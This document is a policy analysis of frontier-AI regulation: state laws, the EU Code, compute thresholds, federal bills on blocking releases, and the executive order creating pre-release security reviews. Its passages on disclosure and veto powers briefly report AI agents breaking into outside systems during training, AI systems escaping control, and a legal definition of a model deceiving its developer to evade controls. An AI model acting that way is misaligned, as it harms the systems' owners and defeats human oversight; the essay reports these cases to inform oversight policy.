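Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation, which American state laws leave out. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

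The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and control the model's availability on the European market, a power that no American state law provides. Its fines can also be much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, or 3% of its turnover. In California, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company that could be fined.

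The European public, however, may see less than Californians do. A signatory sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office, but publishes summaries only to the extent that they help assess or reduce the risks. California has a weaker regulator but makes more of the paperwork public, so researchers and journalists can find mistakes.

### Who sets the acceptable risk

No American state law sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds but requires them to explain how they define them. An early draft took the same approach to safety plans and did "not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

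New York came closest to setting a limit. The bill that passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed the ban. Hochul's concern about vagueness is partly justified, since a company cannot know beforehand what a court would find unreasonable. But courts regularly decide what is unreasonable in negligence cases, and even an imprecise limit would have given them some basis for judging the release itself. Under the amended law, they can judge only whether the company kept its commitments and told the truth.

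Europe's Code goes further by requiring a signatory to decide in advance which risks it would accept, and to proceed only if the model meets that standard. But the company still writes the standard itself, although it must justify it to the AI Office.

When the law makes companies keep their own promises, their legal advisers will tend to recommend vaguer ones. Suppose one company's framework promises outside testing before every release, while a rival's framework promises only to consider it. If both skip the test, only the first company has broken the law.

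Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it could have done so even if the promise had been in its SB 53 framework, provided that it published its reasons.

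### Would a Claude model of 2026 fall under these laws?

Everything above depends on whether a model exceeds the computing threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

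Suppose Anthropic spent 6 × 10²⁵ operations on one of them. (The figure is invented, but fits Kaplan's statement.) That is 60% of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so the model isn't a "frontier model" in those states. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, or report a critical safety incident that involved it, though California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. The same model is at six times the European threshold of 10²⁵, so the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

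If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a large frontier developer under the state laws and needs a framework. But that framework has to apply only to models above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has some such models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that they include its largest, Mythos and Fable.

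A model can be covered even if its original training run falls below the threshold, because all three states also count the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. For example, a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it counts as a frontier model although neither stage would qualify alone. This rule doesn't extend coverage to most Claude models, because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN relays.

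Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, leaves a larger gap. A company might spend 3 × 10²⁶ operations on a large model, then 4 × 10²⁵ on a smaller one that learns from it and could gain much of its ability. The state laws do not mention counting the larger model's computation toward the smaller one's total, so the smaller model would probably fall outside them. New York's 2025 bill expressly included some distilled models, but the amended act does not. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which narrows the gap but may not close it.

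Fixed thresholds also weaken with time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today would take 10²⁶ in a year and about 3 × 10²⁵ in two. It would fall below even the European threshold in a little over three years. Legislators could reasonably have expected larger training runs to offset this. In early 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a passage Willison quotes. Many of its later models were still below 10²⁶.

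Outsiders have trouble checking which developers exceed the compute threshold. Brookings wrote in an explanation of SB 53 that no current model met the threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement. Developers usually keep their training compute figures secret from competitors, so a regulator would have to ask for them.

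Compute still has an advantage as a test because a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts. It cannot know in advance how a model will score on a test of ability, especially a classified one like the benchmark in Executive Order 14409. Another possible test is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss abilities that a model gains in that stage.

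Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish described 10²⁶ as a starting point. He expects the change to bring more Claude models than rivals' models under the rules, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. He also wants rules to be based partly on what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

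David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objects that a bill with the lower threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that more companies would cross the threshold each year as computing gets cheaper. A revenue test like the states' would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

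Europe's design works better than a single compute threshold. A model trained with compute above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

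### Do disclosure duties change conduct?

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. This was presumably the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. If the model was below the threshold, SB 53 did not require a report.

A larger model might not have triggered a report either. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If nobody was hurt, only the fourth could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over almost every part of that definition. Regulators could often learn the most from near misses, but the law covers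 few of them.

The duty to follow a framework has already led to one public dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cyberattack. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that risk level, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Only the Attorney General can take such a case to court, and would also have to show that the model passed the computing threshold.

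Much of what companies file is not public. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public-records law. The first official count of incidents, with names removed, is due on January 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of reports means that little went wrong or that most problems didn't meet the law's definition of an incident.

Supporters of disclosure still have a plausible case. SB 53's preamble notes that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. A legal duty to publish keeps a company from quietly stopping when competition gets harder. It also gives critics a fixed text to hold the company to, as the Midas Project did, and makes a false reassurance more expensive than a broken voluntary promise.

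Sceptics can answer that publication works only if readers can spot what is wrong. METR needed access to internal data to find that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the speed-up from AI. Anthropic had agreed to that review voluntarily, and SB 53 would not have required it. Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to comparable documents, but they will check only whether a developer complied with the law and its own framework, so they could find full compliance at a company whose framework allows too much risk.

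## Who should have the power to stop a release?

No American state law lets an official keep a dangerous model off the market. In 2026, members of Congress and two AI companies drafted federal proposals that would create such a power or come close to it. The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Most would let a developer release its model unless an official or a judge intervenes, while a licensing law would make the developer wait for an official's approval.

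### From testing to licensing

The weakest power is to test a model and publish the results. OpenAI's June blueprint would require developers to have the most capable models evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before releasing them to the public. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

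The deadline protects developers from a slow agency. But as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out, it also means the test binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. A future Congress could effectively end the requirement just by cutting CAISI's budget. OpenAI would make testing compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise, which is sensible but could postpone the requirement indefinitely.

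Two days after OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its rules for frontier AI resembled California's. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CAISI would be written into law, but its standards would be voluntary, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

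A stronger power is to order corrections. Suppose testers find that a model will help with a cyberattack if the user describes it as a training exercise. An official could order the company to fix this by a set date and fine it for each day of delay, without forbidding the release. Trahan's November revision of the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, includes correction orders and an Office of AI Security.

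The government could also block a model, and proposals differ on whether a judge should be involved before or after it does so. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published on October 16. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

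The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, reverses the order by letting the secretary of commerce suspend a model first and the developer go to court afterwards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft by Senate negotiators would also let a company challenge a block in federal court. The draft would add a "duty of care", requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. Under one version, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would bring back something like the ban on unreasonable risk that New York dropped in March.

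Licensing is the strongest power to stop a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal made a similar proposal, which would require the Energy Department to test models before they could reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

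| Proposal | Strongest power over a model | Effect on state frontier-safety laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory test with published findings; no veto | Overrides them | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Frameworks and fines | Overrides them for three years | Discussion draft, June; became the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic's draft | A court can block at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides them; also stops states from suspending models | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
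| Senate negotiators' draft | Government can block; company can challenge in court | Overrides them | No published text in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce secretary can suspend; court review follows | Overrides them on disclosure, audits and incident reports | H.R. 9925; sent to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Correction orders; government can block | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Trahan's revision |
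| SAFE AI Act | Government can block in an emergency | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Outline on November 19; now a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No release without a licence | Leaves stronger state laws in place | New Senate bill |

Three of these rows are stages of one proposal. The FRONTIER Act updates the parts of the Great American AI Act that concern the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. Trahan revised it in November. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the July FRONTIER Act did not mention CAISI and gave most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce.

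### How an emergency order would work

A power to stop a model needs a lot of procedure, as the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. The text would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover all users, purposes and channels or only some of them, and it could apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would have to state the conditions for ending the restrictions.

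Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The company has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, at which the department must show adequate evidence. If the company asks on the last day, the department must decide by April 10. The order lapses on April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order issued that day could last until July 14. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding on the current facts each time.

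Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not escape it through distillation.

Earlier in the process, the bill relies on private inspectors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. State law has no such standard, although weighing uncertain benefits against a small chance of mass death leaves a lot of room for judgement. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

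The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present danger qualifies even if the disaster itself is not close. This is a weakness because a cautious secretary could find such a risk in many frontier models, and a company's lawyers would argue that Congress meant something much narrower.

The emergency power's other weakness is that it would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, because it uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the power to models below it.

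### Should officials have a veto?

A developer collects the profit from a release, while most of the people a disaster would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. Lawsuits only partly correct this imbalance, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. To use invented figures, suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now rather than after two more months of safety work, and the early release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, four times the gain. But if the company is worth $300 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $300 million, which is less than the $500 million it would gain by releasing early.

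Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. OpenAI's blueprint would keep companies liable for severe harm, but the company in this example would still come out ahead. A bad CAISI evaluation might embarrass it into holding back, or might not. This is the best argument for letting someone outside the company stop a release. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups similarly asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They cited the summer's incidents of AI systems escaping control.

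Those incidents also show that models can be dangerous before release. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during internal training and tests, so a veto over public release would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act is better designed on this point than a licence for release alone, because its orders can cover development and internal use.

Opponents of a veto can argue that officials could misjudge a model's risks. Even METR's long study inside Anthropic left wide uncertainty about how fast the company's models were improving. An official deciding whether a model might kill thousands of people would often have less time and a harder question. Wrongly blocking a model would also do harm, for example by leaving hospitals and banks exposed for longer to software flaws it could have found. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because voters will probably blame them for a disaster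 they allowed, but few will notice the benefits of a model they blocked.

Delay is a more manageable problem, at least while there are so few developers. If five companies each released six new versions a year, and each test occupied one team for 30 working days, the testing would take 900 team-days, or about a year's work for four teams. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The teams would need rare expertise and a lot of computing power, but these are mainly funding problems.

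The July FRONTIER Act was vague about who would do this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that a new Commerce Department office would work better than CAISI, which it calls under-resourced. Trahan's Office of AI Security may answer part of that objection. An office also needs to hear about problems, but according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

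Big companies could also capture the system. A licence that takes months and millions of dollars to obtain would inconvenience Google but might put a start-up out of business. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the Act avoids this by covering "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His description is mostly true of the expensive duties, but the emergency power covers any developer whose model passes the compute threshold.

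Preventing AI companies from capturing their inspectors is harder. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and revoke the licence of any that approved unsafe models. But it would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, so they would mainly fear losing their licences.

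ARI argues that the government should do the checking itself until a healthy private assurance market exists, and keep the authority to act if private assurers fail. The market will have to grow quickly in any case. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

The most serious objection to the FRONTIER Act's design is the risk of political abuse. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, but appoints that official and can overrule them. A president could therefore pressure a single subordinate to suspend the model of a company that had criticised the administration.

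The bill contains some protection. The secretary would have to explain a final order in writing, publish it with any redactions justified, and send every order to Congress within three days. An exclusivity clause would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who wanted to punish a company could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give emergency powers to the Homeland Security Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

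Anthropic's draft protects much better against abuse, because no model would come off the market until a judge agreed. Hashim thinks it is clearly the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". That is a criticism, but it is also a fair reason to want a judge. Waiting for a judge would also be slower. If a model is already helping someone attack a power grid, the days a court needs to hear both sides could matter more than anything it learns from them.

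### Prior restraint

The First Amendment may settle part of this dispute. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it allowed a state to license films only if the censor had to prove its case and get a prompt ruling from a judge.

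Whether these rules protect an AI model depends on what the developer is doing with it. Publishing a model's weights looks most like speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a licensing rule for the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Selling access to an agent that operates other people's computers looks more like selling a service. Internal use involves no publication, so the government's case is probably strongest there.

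Courts have also made exceptions for extreme danger. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. If the government tried to stop a company from releasing its model weights, it could cite this case as evidence that a judge will sometimes grant such an order, and the company could cite it as evidence that such orders fail.

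If the *Freedman* conditions apply, Anthropic's draft meets them easily, because the government must go to court and prove its case. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable. A company could immediately argue that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional, but it could not challenge a provisional order on ordinary grounds until the final order was issued, up to 45 days later. The court would then consider only whether the secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, a standard that favours the government.

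A compromise would let the secretary stop a model at once but make the order lapse within, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already put a similar limit on restraining orders they issue without hearing the other side. The compromise would deal with an emergency faster than Anthropic's draft could, and a politically motivated order would last two weeks instead of six. It would still depend on judges who could quickly assess technical evidence, some of it secret.

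A licensing requirement is harder to defend because it holds back every model until an official approves it, including models that nobody has reason to fear. The argument for it gets stronger if dangerous abilities become common among new models, or if a single release could do irreversible damage before an emergency order reached the company.

### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Any of these federal powers would exist alongside state laws unless Congress overrode the state laws, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress by signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws, and agencies to use federal funding as leverage. An executive order cannot repeal a state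 law, and New York still completed its frontier law in March 2026 and Illinois passed a stricter one.

OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules first, Congress adopts the ones the states agree on, and federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks. This would let Congress copy rules that have already passed a state legislature. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the strongest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A federal law built on this consensus would therefore mostly contain what the industry was already doing.

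States can add to federal law if it sets a minimum standard, but not if it sets a maximum. Suppose Congress gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and made that the strictest deadline allowed. Illinois could not shorten it to 24 hours, as it could under a minimum standard, even if the next disaster showed that 72 hours was too long.

The July FRONTIER Act capped what states could require in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, govern their own use of AI and enforce general laws. The bill barred "new substantive obligations", but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models more broadly, but only for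 three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act had no end date.

The bill would have given developers up to a year after it became law to publish their federal frameworks, but its clause overriding state laws had no delay. As a result, California could have lost the power to enforce its framework rules up to a year before any federal ones applied.

Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case. Catastrophic risks cross state borders, and states lack the classified information that federal testers can use. Fifty versions of the same audit would also take safety staff away from more useful work. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes the aim as preventing "a patchwork of state regulations". But the patchwork is still small, because the three frontier laws are so similar.

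Brad Carson, ARI's president, calls preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum into a federal ceiling. States have acted while Congress has not, so overriding them removes a backup in case the federal office is weak or its leaders lose interest. Some conservatives agree, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

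Anthropic's draft would go furthest, by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, since the draft would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research.

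A federal maximum is easiest to justify where federal officials have the staff and authority to do at least as much as the states. None of the 2026 proposals could guarantee that on the day it took effect. If preemption began only after the new office was running, and applied only in the areas it was covering, it would keep most of the benefit of uniform rules without leaving a gap in oversight.

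### The next Congress

By December the debate had moved toward a federal minimum standard. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, none of which overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

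The Senate negotiators' draft is not among the three. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. The negotiators included John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed over who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have to block a model.

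Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Control then shifts toward the Democrats, who are looking for ways to prevent AI's worst harms, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). That improves the prospects of bills that leave state laws alone, but they could still fail, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

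Senators also disagree about whether to create a committee for AI. Cruz's committee now oversees the Commerce Department and its AI testers, and he cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety. A dedicated committee would be less likely to set frontier AI aside for other business, and could build an expert staff. But it would also give AI companies a single panel to lobby, and its members would have to take authority from existing committee chairs, who rarely give it up willingly.

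## What happens when security agencies test models before release?

While Congress debated whether officials should be able to stop a release, the executive branch had already begun to examine models before the public could use them. It was reacting to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept off general sale, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first.

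The AI model Mythos exposed tens of thousands of software flaws, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. To attack, someone must write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. The attack fails if the software's owner repairs the flaw before the exploit is ready, so it matters whether owners or attackers get the model first.

Under Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided who would get a head start against hackers. No law required it to hold the model back or governed how it chose its partners. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, Trump invited developers to share such decisions with the government.

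### The procedure in the order

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cyber agency 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for reviewing those that score high enough. The Federal Register text gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

Suppose a developer has a new model almost ready. It asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides, using the secret threshold. If it is, the developer gives the government access on, say, October 1. The government can have the model to itself for up to 30 days. On October 31 the developer may start giving it to "other trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, but the order sets no date for releasing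 it to anyone else.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day review ends with release to the partners, not to the public as press reports often described, and that nothing limits how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Officials originally planned on 90 days and reportedly cut the period to win over the industry, but the review and the open-ended partner stage together could easily last longer than that. The order also doesn't specify what the government should do with the model while it has it.

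The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement covers only what section 3 authorises. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using its export controls.

### GPT-5.6 and the improvised review

OpenAI was ready to release its next model before the procedure existed. In late June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals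 or hostile governments got access.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. On June 26 it released the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. In practice, OpenAI sent the government customers' names and the government gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

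OpenAI's own rules did not require this treatment. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI placed its strongest version below the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. The model had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release, but objected to making them the "long-term default" because they kept the best tools from users, including network defenders.

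CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead. On July 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, 13 days after the limited launch and about six weeks after officials first saw the model.

A White House official denied that there had been any approval: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* Without that detail, outsiders cannot judge whether the review justified a two-week delay. It did if officials found a serious weakness and OpenAI fixed it, but if the changes were trivial, defenders lost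 two weeks for very little benefit.

### What is known of the framework

The government finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but decided not to publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official telling reporters that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4, officials went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

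Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended those briefings. Their fullest account is in another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August 4. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national-security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. "National security" could include biological weapons as well as hacking, which would go beyond the order's cyber threshold, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing the text. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several agencies would share the review.

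The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which a review of public releases normally doesn't cover. The effect would probably be small, though, because officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. By then, a company's researchers might have used earlier versions for months.

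The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A company can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall published weights, so pre-release review is most valuable for open models. Administration officials told the industry they were considering including open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. But many of the open models that worry U.S. officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, so the change might mostly burden American developers of open models.

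The framework was still secret in early November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, which protects classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the August remark about unclassified material, unless officials regard only parts of the document as classified or have changed their minds.

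### Is this licensing under another name?

Critics argue that the government already runs a licensing system for frontier models, whatever the order calls it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The NSA's director decides, by a secret test, which models need a review.
2. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, so developers knew that the government could act without their consent.
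3. Two weeks after that, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and it did.
4. Officials approved the first customers, and OpenAI opened the model to everyone only once they had no further objection.
5. A developer with a strong new model will therefore expect trouble if it releases the model without officials' agreement. A licence requirement has the same effect.

People who disagree about most AI policy accept some version of this. Adam Conner, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the action against Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also describes a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, prefers the term "soft compliance" but thinks a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a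 national-security risk in its model, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*

No developer is publicly known to have refused a review, so nobody has seen how the government would respond. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and the White House maintains that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers as one way the system could leave gaps.

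The government also has not named a statute that would let it refuse a release under the framework. Just Security argues that courts would quickly strike down a compulsory permit scheme without one. Officials seem to have considered the question. The withheld records include a May draft of an AI security order in which the White House cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discuss legal authorities.

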